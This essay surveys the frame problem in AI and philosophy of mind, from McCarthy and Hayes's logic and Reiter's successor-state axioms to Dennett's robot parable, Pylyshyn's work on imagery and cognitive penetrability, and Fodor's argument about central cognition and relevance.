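# Zenon Pylyshyn on the frame problem: relevance and belief update

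## What is the frame problem, and how did it become a question about relevance?

Zenon Pylyshyn (1937–2022) was a Canadian cognitive scientist who held that thinking is computation over symbols. On this view, a mind stores its beliefs in something like sentences and reasons by operating on them. The frame problem is a difficulty for such systems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ran into it in the 1960s, when they tried to make programs plan with formal logic. If Pylyshyn was right about the mind, people must get around the same difficulty whenever they act. He edited two collections of papers on it, *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987) and, with Kenneth Ford, *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* (1996). By then the name covered several questions, because philosophers had adopted it from logicians and broadened its meaning.

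### The problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in a 1969 paper on the philosophical side of AI. They worked in the *situation calculus*, a formal language in which each action leads from one situation to the next. A property that can change between situations, such as an object's colour or position, is called a *fluent*. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because their axioms did not guarantee that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that as a hypothesis.

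The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. Suppose a robot has two rules: painting an object a certain colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. Object A is red and in the house. The robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules only imply that it is in the garden. They leave open the possibility that moving A changed its colour. To get the obvious answer, the designer has to add two more rules, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting an object doesn't change its position. Logicians call these *frame axioms*.

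Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 10,000 statements, almost all of them too obvious for anyone to think of stating. The count doubles if staying true and staying false each need an axiom, so Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, put it on the order of 2 × A × F, for A actions and F fluents. The designer can't save labour by writing one blanket rule for each property either, because such rules have exceptions. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels*, "if anything is blue, it stays blue" is false in any world that contains paint.

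People seem to assume by default that an action changes nothing except where there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this default because it is *monotonic*, meaning that extra premises can add conclusions but never remove any. Conclusions drawn by default have to be withdrawn when exceptions turn up, and nobody can list the exceptions in advance. For example, we normally conclude that moving an object does not change its colour, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if the object is moved into a pot of paint.

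So logicians built non-monotonic systems, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, which seemed to capture common sense, used a predicate for abnormality. A fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, and the reasoner considers only models (ways the world could be, given the axioms) with no more abnormality than the axioms require.

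Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that minimizing abnormal events can fail to produce the intended conclusion. Their example is known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at him. In the intended model, the only abnormal event is that Fred stops being alive when the shot hits him. In another model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot is harmless and Fred lives. That model also contains one abnormal event. Neither model's abnormalities can be reduced further, so both count as minimal. Only conclusions that are true in both models follow, so the logic does not establish that Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott argued that the other leading non-monotonic logics, including one that McDermott had helped to devise, have the same weakness.

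Lormand (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Frame Problem*, reports two explanations of why the second model is plainly wrong. Some researchers prefer the first model because it applies persistence forward in time, so the gun's state during the wait is settled before the shot. Others point out that the story gives no reason for the gun to become unloaded, whereas the shooting gives a reason for Fred to die. The second explanation suggests an entirely different way of writing the axioms.

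### Reiter's solution

One can specify which actions could change each property, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits this approach to Andrew Haas (1987) and gives the example of a robot holding an object. If the robot is holding the object in one situation and not in the next, then the action in between was putting it down. This axiom implies that the robot still holds the object after painting, walking or talking.

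Raymond Reiter turned the idea into a general recipe in 1991. For each fluent F, the designer writes one *successor-state axiom*. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives its general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The formula γ⁺ covers every case in which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers every case in which it makes F false. So a property holds after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

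For the painted object the axiom comes out as follows:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (c′ ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, c′))]

Now suppose the action is moving A to the garden. Moving is not painting (the theory needs a standard assumption that actions with different names are different actions), so neither clause about paint applies, and A is blue after the move if and only if it was blue before. This follows without a frame axiom because the "if and only if" makes the list of causes complete, so any action not on the list leaves A's color unchanged. Similarly, in the Yale story, waiting is not among the actions that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded and Fred dies.

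A world with 200 properties needs only 200 successor-state axioms, regardless of the number of actions, instead of nearly 10,000 frame axioms.

Reiter's method requires the designer to list every way in which a property can come to be true or false. If nobody thought of the pot of paint, the colour axiom will entail that an object dropped into the pot keeps its old colour. Lormand objects that Reiter avoids huge numbers of axioms only by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones. That objection seems fair for a robot in a kitchen, but less fair for many of the systems that logicians actually build. Lespérance and colleagues, for example, apply the method to software that schedules meetings. An appointment stays in a user's diary until some agent removes it, and raising someone's salary does not affect it. The list of causes is complete because the designers decided what the actions would be.

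The basic recipe has two further limits that matter for what came later. First, it leaves out indirect effects, such as a moving cup carrying its spoon, although Lespérance and colleagues note an extension that compiles such effects into the axioms. Second, it reduces the number of axioms to write more than the amount of computation. Thielscher separates the representational problem (how much one must write down to specify what does not change) from the inferential one (how much work it takes to derive what does not change). In his example, a nephew stirs milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it and dies, and the reasoner has to show that the milk was poisoned. Deriving her death from the drink requires the fact that she was still alive after the stirring, and the program has to apply a separate axiom to carry that fact forward. In a long plan, it must do this for every fact it will need,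 at every step in between. Thielscher's own calculus partly removes this burden by treating a whole state as a single term, so that updating one part carries the rest forward.

The default rule for persistence that Reiter proposed in 1980 also worked, although the Yale result had seemed to show that it failed. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), shows that Hanks and McDermott had tested a different rule, written with McCarthy's abnormality predicate. Reiter's original rule corresponds closely to rules in the programming language Prolog, and it became the basis of practical software.

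This is why logicians now generally consider the problem solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved", with solutions still being improved for harder cases such as simultaneous actions and continuous change. Reiter's solution is now standard in current work. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) adopts it in a line of background, and *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) defines a basic theory of action to include one successor-state axiom per fluent.

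### Dennett's robots

Philosophers had meanwhile been asking a broader question. In 1978 Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs, when it acts, revises them so that they stay roughly true to the world. He put this question without mentioning axioms or logic. His later essay *Cognitive Wheels*, which Pylyshyn included in the 1987 collection, broadened it again with a story about three robots.

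The robot R1 has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has stored this fact but does not infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb goes off.

Its designers conclude that a robot must work out the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. They build R1D1, which starts deducing these effects. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off just after it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn.

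The next model, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is ignoring thousands of implications, and that it adds each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb then goes off.

Reiter's axioms could save R1, provided someone had included the fact that things on a wagon move with the wagon. They would shorten each of R1D1's proofs about the walls, but they would not stop it from considering the walls at all, which was its fatal mistake. R2D1 shows why another layer of rules does not obviously fix this, since a robot that must inspect an implication before discarding it has already spent the time. Dennett cites a related complaint by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a deductive system given axioms about relevance still produces all the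 unwanted theorems, along with new ones about their irrelevance. Dennett wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and picks the part it uses without going through the rest.

Dennett argues that the frame problem is more than the old problem of induction, which is how past experience justifies expectations about the future. He imagines that R1D1 has an endless list of the effects of pulling the wagon, each with its correct probability, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot has nothing left to learn by induction, but it still has to find the one number that matters before the bomb explodes.

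McDermott and Hayes, among others in AI, protested that these further issues had nothing to do with the original problem. They were right about the history, and Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking their term. He kept using it because, he argued, a solution to the narrow problem may only move the real difficulty elsewhere. Whether or not that justifies the shared name, solving the logicians' problem does not automatically solve Dennett's.

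### Three questions under one name

Much of the disagreement disappears once the questions have separate names. The *logical frame problem* is how to represent in logic what an action leaves unchanged, without writing a separate statement for each thing that stays the same. It is a question about notation, and Reiter's axioms answer it well.

*Belief update* is the task of changing stored beliefs so that they stay true after an action or a new piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot must revise its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature or the teapot. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot must also revise its record of where the spoon is. A machine that knew as much as a person could not feasibly check every stored belief after every movement. Most programs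 therefore follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing the records that the action is known to affect and leaving the rest alone. This takes little computation and usually works, but it can miss side effects such as the spoon's movement, and it gives the robot no way to determine whether it has made every necessary change.

The *relevance problem* is how a system can find the beliefs that matter to a decision without first examining all the others. It can remain even when every belief is true and up to date, as it does for R1D1 with its perfect probabilities. It also depends on the task, whereas the other two questions need not. If the robot with the teacup is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. A designer could write rules for which facts count in which context,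 but the robot would then have to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it could do so only by picking out relevant features in some wider context, which it would also have to recognise, and so on without end.

Fast retrieval does not by itself solve the relevance problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But someone must first type in the two words. The relevance problem is how a reasoner would come to think of bananas and mandolins when no one supplies the search terms.

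## What did Pylyshyn say about the frame problem?

Pylyshyn edited two books on the frame problem but wrote little about it himself. The argument that is most clearly his own takes up about two pages of *Imagery and Artificial Intelligence* (1978), a chapter in which he argued against the idea that people think with something like pictures in the head. He brought in the frame problem because he thought believers in mental pictures were overlooking a difficulty that robot designers had run into.

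### Acting and planning

Pylyshyn describes a robot that can see, move about, grasp objects and follow simple sequences of commands. While it only carries out commands, he says, it has no trouble with inconsistencies in its model of the world, because it can watch what happens and update the model. But when it gets a more general goal, it has to plan a series of actions in advance, and it can't watch the results of an action it hasn't performed. So after each planned action it must in effect recompute its representation of the entire world, since the action might affect any part of it, and this may even require the laws of physics.

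When a robot carries a cup across a room, a spoon in the cup moves too, whether or not the robot knows anything about spoons. Pylyshyn says the environment supplies such consequences "for free". But when the robot only reasons about carrying the cup, it can't conclude that the spoon will move unless it has some knowledge that implies this. Pylyshyn thought this partly explained why the early proposals for solving the frame problem, including McCarthy and Hayes's, seemed so complicated and unnatural. They had to spell out a great deal of knowledge that people use without noticing and may not need at all when they simply act.

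Planning involves updating beliefs in response to imagined actions. Dennett's question of the same year was about beliefs after a real action, but Pylyshyn thought planning was harder than acting.

That contrast seems too sharp. A robot can observe only what is within range of its sensors. Once it has carried the cup into the next room, it can't see whether the teapot is still in the cupboard, so it has to infer where the teapot is, just as it would when planning. Observation can also come too late, as it would for a robot that noticed the bomb on its wagon only after pulling the wagon out.

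The claim that a planner must recompute everything also looks too strong since Reiter's 1991 work, because a planner with successor-state axioms can derive only the facts it needs. But someone had to write those axioms, so Reiter's method fits Pylyshyn's more basic point that a reasoner must already know the effects of actions, while an agent in the world can often learn them by looking.

### The knowledge behind a mental image

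The psychologist Roger Shepard and his colleagues had shown people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object. Their answer times increased linearly with the angle between the two views. The obvious explanation was that people turn a mental image until it matches, and a larger turn takes longer because the image must pass through every position in between. Many psychologists concluded that the image was *analogue*, meaning roughly that it represents a continuous change by changing continuously itself, as the column in a thermometer does. A list of symbols does not seem to have intermediate positions.

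Pylyshyn saw this as another attempt to get the consequences without having to work them out. When someone turns a real wooden figure by its top, the laws of physics keep it rigid, so the bottom turns too. Nothing guarantees that a mental image will behave the same way. The person has to know what the bottom of the figure does when the top turns. A theory that describes the image in symbols has to include this knowledge explicitly, which makes it look clumsy and complicated. A theory in which "the image rotates" looks simpler only because it leaves the knowledge out.

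Pylyshyn made an exception for the case where the medium of thought itself follows the laws of physics, since the bottom of the image would then come along without anyone knowing that it should. The Gestalt psychologists had tried, to some extent, to attribute such laws to brain tissue. Without them, the knowledge must be in the representation or in the process that interprets it. Pylyshyn thought the evidence was against the exception, because a medium that obeyed physics should give people the right answer about an imagined action even when they lack the relevant knowledge. He cited Jean Piaget's observations of children and experiments by I. P. Howard, in which people without that knowledge imagined an action and came to false conclusions about its result.

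This rests on a general claim that nobody can tell what a representation contains without knowing how it is read. A Mercator map has both compass directions and relative areas on the paper, but only the directions carry information. Designers can also shift work between the stored structure and the reader. A plain list of logical propositions is simple to store, but getting answers out of it takes theorem-proving that grows explosively. A densely cross-referenced network can answer common questions by simple matching because the work was done when the information was stored. A mental picture seems to take no work to store or read because we tacitly imagine an intelligent person looking at it.

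In one of the chapter's notes, Pylyshyn considers a program that stores people in a list in order of height and reads the list from the front. If Ann comes before Bob and Bob before Carol, the program will find Ann before Carol without a stored rule that "taller than" is transitive. Pylyshyn agrees that finding such representations is an important goal for writing efficient programs. But the designer used the rule when deciding to put the people on a single list, so a psychologist who copies the design has moved the knowledge outside the model without explaining it.

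Shepard's straight line still needs an explanation, and in 1978 Pylyshyn addressed it by asking whether rotation behaves like a basic mental operation. If it does, turning an image through a given angle should take the same time whatever the image shows. The published rates differed widely. Line drawings of simple three-dimensional objects seemed to turn at about 60 degrees per second, and letters of the alphabet at about 360. Other studies found that the rate depended on whether a figure had distinctive landmarks, and that people showed no sign of rotating some dot patterns that lacked them. Pylyshyn's own data showed effects of practice and of the kind of judgement people had to make. Recordings of eye movements suggested that people were searching the figures and comparing them piece by piece.

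These results are evidence against the theory that people rotate a whole image in a single rigid turn at a fixed speed. They are weaker evidence against a looser analogue theory, in which complicated images are harder to hold together and so turn more slowly. Pylyshyn himself listed hybrid proposals, including one in which people rotate small parts of a figure one after another, and said that nobody could tell how they would fare without a detailed model. He ended the chapter by saying that he had not refuted analogue representation, and that he also wasn't satisfied that the symbolic alternatives could handle every kind of knowledge.

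### One belief changes the answer

Pylyshyn later relied more heavily on a different explanation of such data, which he sets out in *Mental imagery* (2002). People asked to imagine something take this as a request to simulate what they would see if it were happening. They know that real objects take longer to turn further, so they take longer too. The straight line would then reflect what people believe about objects and would not be evidence about the format of images.

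He decided between explanations of this kind with a test he called *cognitive penetrability*. A pattern of behaviour is cognitively penetrable if it changes in a rational way when the person's beliefs or goals change, which means it depends on what the person knows. A pattern that stays the same whatever the person believes may belong to the fixed machinery of the mind, which he called the *cognitive architecture*.

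In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn explains the idea with an imaginary box that sends out electrical pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, but the order is reversed after a certain pattern of long and short pulses. An engineer who looked for a circuit responsible for this would never find one, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. A single short pulse is E, a pair is I, and the order follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German words instead, the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring.

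He treats imagery in the same way. People who have memorised a map take longer to move their attention between two places on the imagined map if the places are far apart, which looks like evidence that the image has real distances in it. But Pylyshyn invites the reader to imagine a light going off at the beach and another coming on at the lighthouse, and asks whether attention had to travel across the map to see it. Anyone can also imagine a baseball that flies off into the sky or jumps from one place to another. Geometry is a harder case for him, because people seem unable to imagine a four-dimensional block however much they want to. Pylyshyn suggests that they may not know what one would look like, but concedes that the answer isn't obvious. He also admits that "in my heart of hearts" he doesn't believe imagery is just like other reasoning. He claims only that nobody has yet explained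 how it differs.

The example that matters most for the question of relevance concerns language. Pylyshyn compares two sentences:

- John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it.
- John gave the book to Fred because he wanted to read it.

Most readers take "he" to be John in the first sentence and Fred in the second, because they know what books are for and who has a thing after someone gives it away. Now suppose that John was teaching Fred to read and had promised him the book as a reward for finishing it. With this one new belief, readers take "he" in the first sentence to be Fred, even though the sentence and their ability to understand English haven't changed.

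He had used a similar pair of sentences in a talk in Toronto in June 1987, *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge*. In them, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they were communists". He said that "they" usually means the councillors in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. But this depends on knowledge of councillors, official attitudes to communists, recent history, the day's news, "and so on without limit", and he said nobody could wire a machine once and for all to get every such case right. The example had failed when he used it in Florence. Most of the city's councillors were communists, so his listeners took "they" to mean the councillors in both sentences.

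Pylyshyn uses these sentences to show that the choice of reading comes from knowledge and inference. He does not mention the frame problem when he discusses them, but the connection is fairly direct. A designer who wanted a program to interpret the sentence about the book might give it a list of relevant facts about books and giving. That list would not cover the story of the promise, and a longer list would fail to cover some other story. So the program has to be able to use any of its beliefs, which raises the relevance problem. Cognitive penetrability shows that a distant belief can make a difference, but it does not explain how a mind comes to think of that belief in time.

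In the same talk Pylyshyn came close to stating the second half. "To a first approximation," he said, being intelligent means knowing a lot and being able to access the knowledge when it is appropriate. He mentioned Xcon, a commercial program with about 2,500 elementary facts, and Internist, a medical program with nearly a hundred times as many. Both, he said, performed well only over a narrow range of problems. He also described experts who find barely visible ships in aerial photographs by using what they know about harbours, rivers and the shipping industry, along with anything else that might be relevant.

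Pylyshyn did not conclude that machines could never do this. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had argued that machines were too rigid to serve as models of the mind, because their structure fixes what they can do. Pylyshyn replied that Köhler was mistaken. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that a machine with a fixed structure can imitate any system that someone can describe formally, provided that it contains a representation of that system. This answers Köhler, but it doesn't show that a machine can find the relevant belief quickly. Turing's result is about what a machine can compute given unlimited time and memory, whereas Dennett's robots had to act before a bomb went off.

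### The two books

Pylyshyn edited *The Robot's Dilemma*, which appeared in the year of that talk, but wrote none of its eight chapters. His influence shows mainly in the choice of contributors, who disagreed about what the frame problem was and whether AI had it. In their chapter titles, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the problem "computationally insoluble", while McDermott called AI innocent of it. Hayes wrote about what the problem is and isn't, and Fodor also contributed a chapter.

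The second book, *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* (1996), grew out of a 1989 workshop on human and machine cognition. Dennett, Hayes, Lars-Erik Janlert and Clark Glymour contributed to both books. Pylyshyn again had no chapter, but he wrote the introduction, *The Frame Problem Blues. Once More, with Feeling*, whose title suggests some weariness.

In its abstract, Pylyshyn reports that some writers had divided the problem into subproblems, sometimes declaring that the hard ones were not the real frame problem. Others had offered formal "solutions" (the quotation marks are his) to certain aspects of it. More often, he says, the message was that the problem could be solved only piecemeal, in special circumstances, with heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work. Some people went further and said that a solution is unnecessary because humans don't solve the problem either. In their view,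 we get along as best we can and plan in a way that is, in a phrase he takes from Dennett, "good enough for government work".

Pylyshyn presents that line as something people have said, and in the abstract he does not say whether he agrees. His own view is clearer in a note to the 1978 chapter, where he writes that he does not mean to suggest that people solve the frame problem as AI researchers describe it. He thinks that our ability to plan is rather limited precisely because we cannot bring all the relevant facts to bear. So he accepted the premise of the "good enough" reply nearly twenty years before he reported it.

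In the same note, Pylyshyn says that when people do anticipate events successfully, they use many kinds of knowledge, including tacit knowledge of physical laws. A theory of planning has to explain that success, even if it is patchy. Someone packing for a journey may forget a phone charger, but she does not spend time checking that packing leaves the walls the same colour. The "good enough" reply seems right to lower the standard that a theory has to meet, but it does not explain how people meet even the lower standard. Pylyshyn's view of heuristics is less clear. His remarks about the ordered list show that he valued special-purpose shortcuts in engineering and doubted that they would explain much psychology, but they leave open whether he thought heuristics were the best anyone can do.

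In his 1978 chapter, Pylyshyn wrote that reasoning about actions leads to "a very difficult set of problems". At the end of the chapter he said that researchers were still far from understanding what symbolic data structures mean, and he gave this as a reason not to abandon such structures too early. People sometimes describe him as holding that the frame problem reveals a deep gap in our understanding of the mind, but the record supports only a milder version of this. The most dramatic phrases come from others. Dennett wrote of a "new, deep epistemological problem" in his essay about the robots, and "one of the hard problems of artificial intelligence" comes from the publisher's description of *The Robot's Dilemma*. Fodor, with whom Pylyshyn wrote about cognitive architecture in 1988, turned the frame problem into a doubt about how much of the mind a computational theory could explain.

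## How is the problem connected with Fodor's account of central cognition?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was one of the main defenders of the view that thinking is computation over symbols. But in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that although this view worked well for perception, nobody knew how it could work for the processes that fix beliefs and make plans. He called these processes *central* and used the frame problem to show why they are so hard to explain.

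### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument starts with perception. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) calls a process *encapsulated* when it can use only a restricted store of information. The blink reflex is encapsulated. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even if you are certain that she would never hurt you, because the reflex can't use that belief. Unlike a reflex, perception has to infer what is out there from incomplete evidence, but Fodor argues that it is encapsulated too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. So the visual system makes inferences without access to everything the person knows. This makes vision easier to study, since a theory of vision doesn't have to include a theory of everything else people think about.

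Fodor compares central processes to science, where the evidence for a theory can come from any field. He calls reasoning *isotropic* if any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. In *Holism Without Tears*, McClamrock (1989) describes how a seemingly irrelevant fact, the brand of coffee you are drinking, could bear on how you should vote. Suppose the coffee came from a friend who has been urging you to vote Republican, and you know that all decent people are boycotting that brand. The brand then gives you a reason to distrust your friend's advice.

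Fodor also calls central reasoning *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, by which he means that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Suppose your kitchen light goes out, the fridge falls silent and the street lamps are dark. Three unrelated faults could explain this, and so could a power cut. You conclude that there is a power cut because this makes your beliefs as a whole simpler, and you couldn't discover that by examining your belief about the fridge on its own.

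A computer responds to the form of its symbols, meaning which symbols there are and how they are arranged, and a sentence has the same form wherever it occurs. Fodor developed this point in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), which Ludwig and Schneider (2008) examine in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. In one of his examples, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the same sentence expresses it in both cases. So how much a thought complicates a plan doesn't seem to depend on the thought's form, which is all that a computer can use.

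In 1983 Fodor proposed, half-jokingly, a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. By 2000 he was arguing that the classical computational theory is false of central cognition. This is a much stronger claim than one about our ignorance, so it needs a stronger argument.

### Properties of the whole system

Ludwig and Schneider reply that Fodor confuses what a belief contributes to a system with the result of adding it. Adding a gram to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding the same gram to a star that is about to collapse under its own mass may change the star's size enormously. Similarly, the sentence about the wind can have the same form in both plans and still affect them differently, because the plans contain different things. A program could detect the difference by finding that one plan has a step that requires wind.

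Fodor himself accepted a case in which the same sentence affects different texts differently. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text with an odd number of words makes the number even, and adding it to a text with an even number makes it odd, but the sentence contributes three words either way. He thought simplicity was different because a thought doesn't add the same amount of complexity to every theory. But the reply to him requires only that the form of the sentence stay constant, since that form can interact with the forms of other sentences to produce different amounts of complexity. This seems enough to defeat the argument that computation *cannot* deal with properties of a whole belief system.

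It doesn't show that computation can deal with them quickly. To find out whether a new belief fits with all the others, a program may have to consider a great many combinations. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated this with a calculation about truth tables. One way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a table with a row for every combination of true and false. Each extra independent belief doubles the number of rows, so 138 beliefs, far fewer than a person has, need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, would still need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

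The calculation rules out one crude method, but logicians have better ones. Modern programs can often test the consistency of thousands of statements by discarding huge blocks of combinations at once. Looking through a list of beliefs one at a time also takes much less computation than considering every combination. Still, the calculation shows that no reasoner can check everything against everything else, so a mind that is open to any belief has to leave most possibilities unexamined. Ludwig and Schneider agree that this problem of relevance remains despite their argument. They regard it as an empirical puzzle about how people find the right facts in time, which further research might solve.

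### Does anyone consider all the evidence?

In his chapter for Pylyshyn's 1987 collection, Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An encapsulated process has little difficulty with this, because it can use only a small store of information. But according to Fodor, a rational reasoner considers all the relevant evidence available, or at least a sample that isn't arbitrary. He thought that people's central processes do this, and that nobody knew how. Several critics replied that people don't reason this way.

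Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, argue that Fodor described an ideal of rationality that no physical system could meet. People can rarely tell in advance which evidence is relevant. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory of evolution, and only later saw how it bore on that theory. So a reasoner who had to be sure of considering everything relevant would have to go through every fact in the universe. Any rule for skipping facts might skip one that mattered, and Dietrich and Fields count a system that uses such a rule as encapsulated. They conclude that the mind's central processes are encapsulated too.

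They also question whether the mind has a store of beliefs to search. You believe that it is dark inside your liver and that there are no horses on the moon, but you probably hadn't stored either belief before reading this sentence. If people generate such beliefs when they need them, checking every belief against each new one would require generating them all first.

The argument succeeds against the idea that people consider all the relevant evidence, but it goes too far in treating every omission as encapsulation. Fodor's modules lack access to information because of how the mind is built, and this limit is more or less permanent. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can't make her visual system use the knowledge that they are equal. Someone who drives to a shop on Sunday and finds it closed, by contrast, may have known that it closes on Sundays. She could have thought of it,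 and would have stayed at home if anyone had reminded her. Her reasoning had access to the belief even though she failed to use it, and isotropy requires only that access.

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue against Fodor's standard with an everyday example. You are cooking dinner for Granny and decide on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specialises in it. You have years of other evidence about her tastes, perhaps including a remark that good veal is no longer available, but you don't think of most of it. You wouldn't want to, because if you considered everything before forming each belief, you would form very few.

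They propose a kind of rationality that takes account of effort as well as benefits. By their definition, information is more relevant the more it affects a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells her more for no more effort. It is also more relevant than a roundabout sentence that tells her the same thing about her prize only after she works out whether 49 is the square root of 2207.

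No mind could calculate the relevance of every possible combination of facts. Sperber and Wilson think that it needs only reasonable expectations of relevance. It can start with whatever is easiest to notice and whatever comes most readily to mind. This is likely to work because attention and memory already favour things that tend to matter. People notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes. Several lines of thought compete for the mind's effort at any time, and it stops pursuing one as effort shifts to others that are still producing new conclusions. The mind doesn't need to calculate any of this, just as someone can climb a hill in fog by feeling which way the ground rises.

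Such a mind will sometimes abandon a thought that would have led to something important. Sperber and Wilson accept this and say that an isolated individual would have no chance of making a scientific discovery. This weakens Fodor's comparison between individual thought and science. If science succeeds because many people share the search and communicate their results, we can infer little from its success about what one mind can do in a moment.

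McDermott had made the related point in the 1987 book that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Novice chess players, for example, often miss a consequence of a move even though everything they need to work it out is on the board. Fodor's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through his later books, was that human limits don't explain how the mind decides where to stop looking. A person who considered only the last three things she had heard would finish quickly but make terrible decisions. Theories of shortcuts have to explain why the facts people consider are so often useful.

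A large part of the explanation must be that memory is well organised. If beliefs about snakes are stored together, a simple search that begins with "snake" will find useful ones. Sperber and Wilson rely on this kind of organisation but say that they have no theory of memory. Pylyshyn's 1978 remarks about densely cross-referenced networks apply here. Such networks answer common questions quickly because someone cross-referenced the information when storing it. A program's designer can do this, but in a person the cross-references have to come from evolution and learning, and a theory of relevance has to explain how.

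Dietrich and Fields suggest a way to find connections that nobody has prepared in advance. As well as considering the obviously relevant beliefs, the mind could compare a new hypothesis with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, perhaps just in form. Most of these comparisons would lead nowhere, but a few would turn up useful analogies. They only sketch this idea and don't say how many useless comparisons a mind could manage.

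McClamrock shows how a process with restricted access to information could still respond to distant beliefs. When Mick Jagger sings, you may be unable to tell whether the words are "he prayed" or "depraved", but once you have read the lyrics, you hear the right words. McClamrock offers an explanation on which hearing could still be encapsulated. It is based on *priming*, the effect by which seeing the word "nurse" makes people quicker to recognise "doctor". The rest of the mind may supply the hearing system with a candidate, which the system then tests by its own limited means. Any belief could then affect what you hear if it prompted a candidate.

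McClamrock suggests that conceptual thought may work in a similar way, and claims only that Fodor's argument doesn't rule this out. That seems right, because the fact that evidence can come from anywhere doesn't show that any single process has to survey all of it. But the song is an easy case because the lyric sheet supplies the candidate. Someone planning a journey has to come up with her own candidates, so she still faces the difficulty of finding the relevant belief.

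### Fridgeons

In his 1987 chapter, Fodor also gives the example of a *fridgeon*, which he defines as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. So every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches the fridge on and stops being one when he switches it off.

Fodor criticises the "sleeping dog" strategy of changing only the records that an action is known to affect. The strategy takes little computation only if most actions leave most facts unchanged, and Fodor points out that this depends on which facts one counts. If a robot tracks colours and positions, switching on a fridge changes almost none of its records. If it also records whether each particle is a "fridgeon", Fodor's term for any particle that exists while his fridge is on, the same action changes an astronomical number of records.

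Hayes replied in the same book that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand argued at greater length that Fodor's puzzle and Dennett's have only a superficial resemblance to the frame problem in AI, and that slight variations on familiar AI methods solve them. On the technical question, the critics are right. A designer who wanted to include fridgeons could write a single definition:

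Fridgeon(x, s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ On(fridge, s)

By this definition, x is a fridgeon in situation s if and only if x is a particle and the fridge is on in s. The program then stores one fact about the fridge and changes only that fact when someone flips the switch. It can compute whether a particular particle is a fridgeon when asked.

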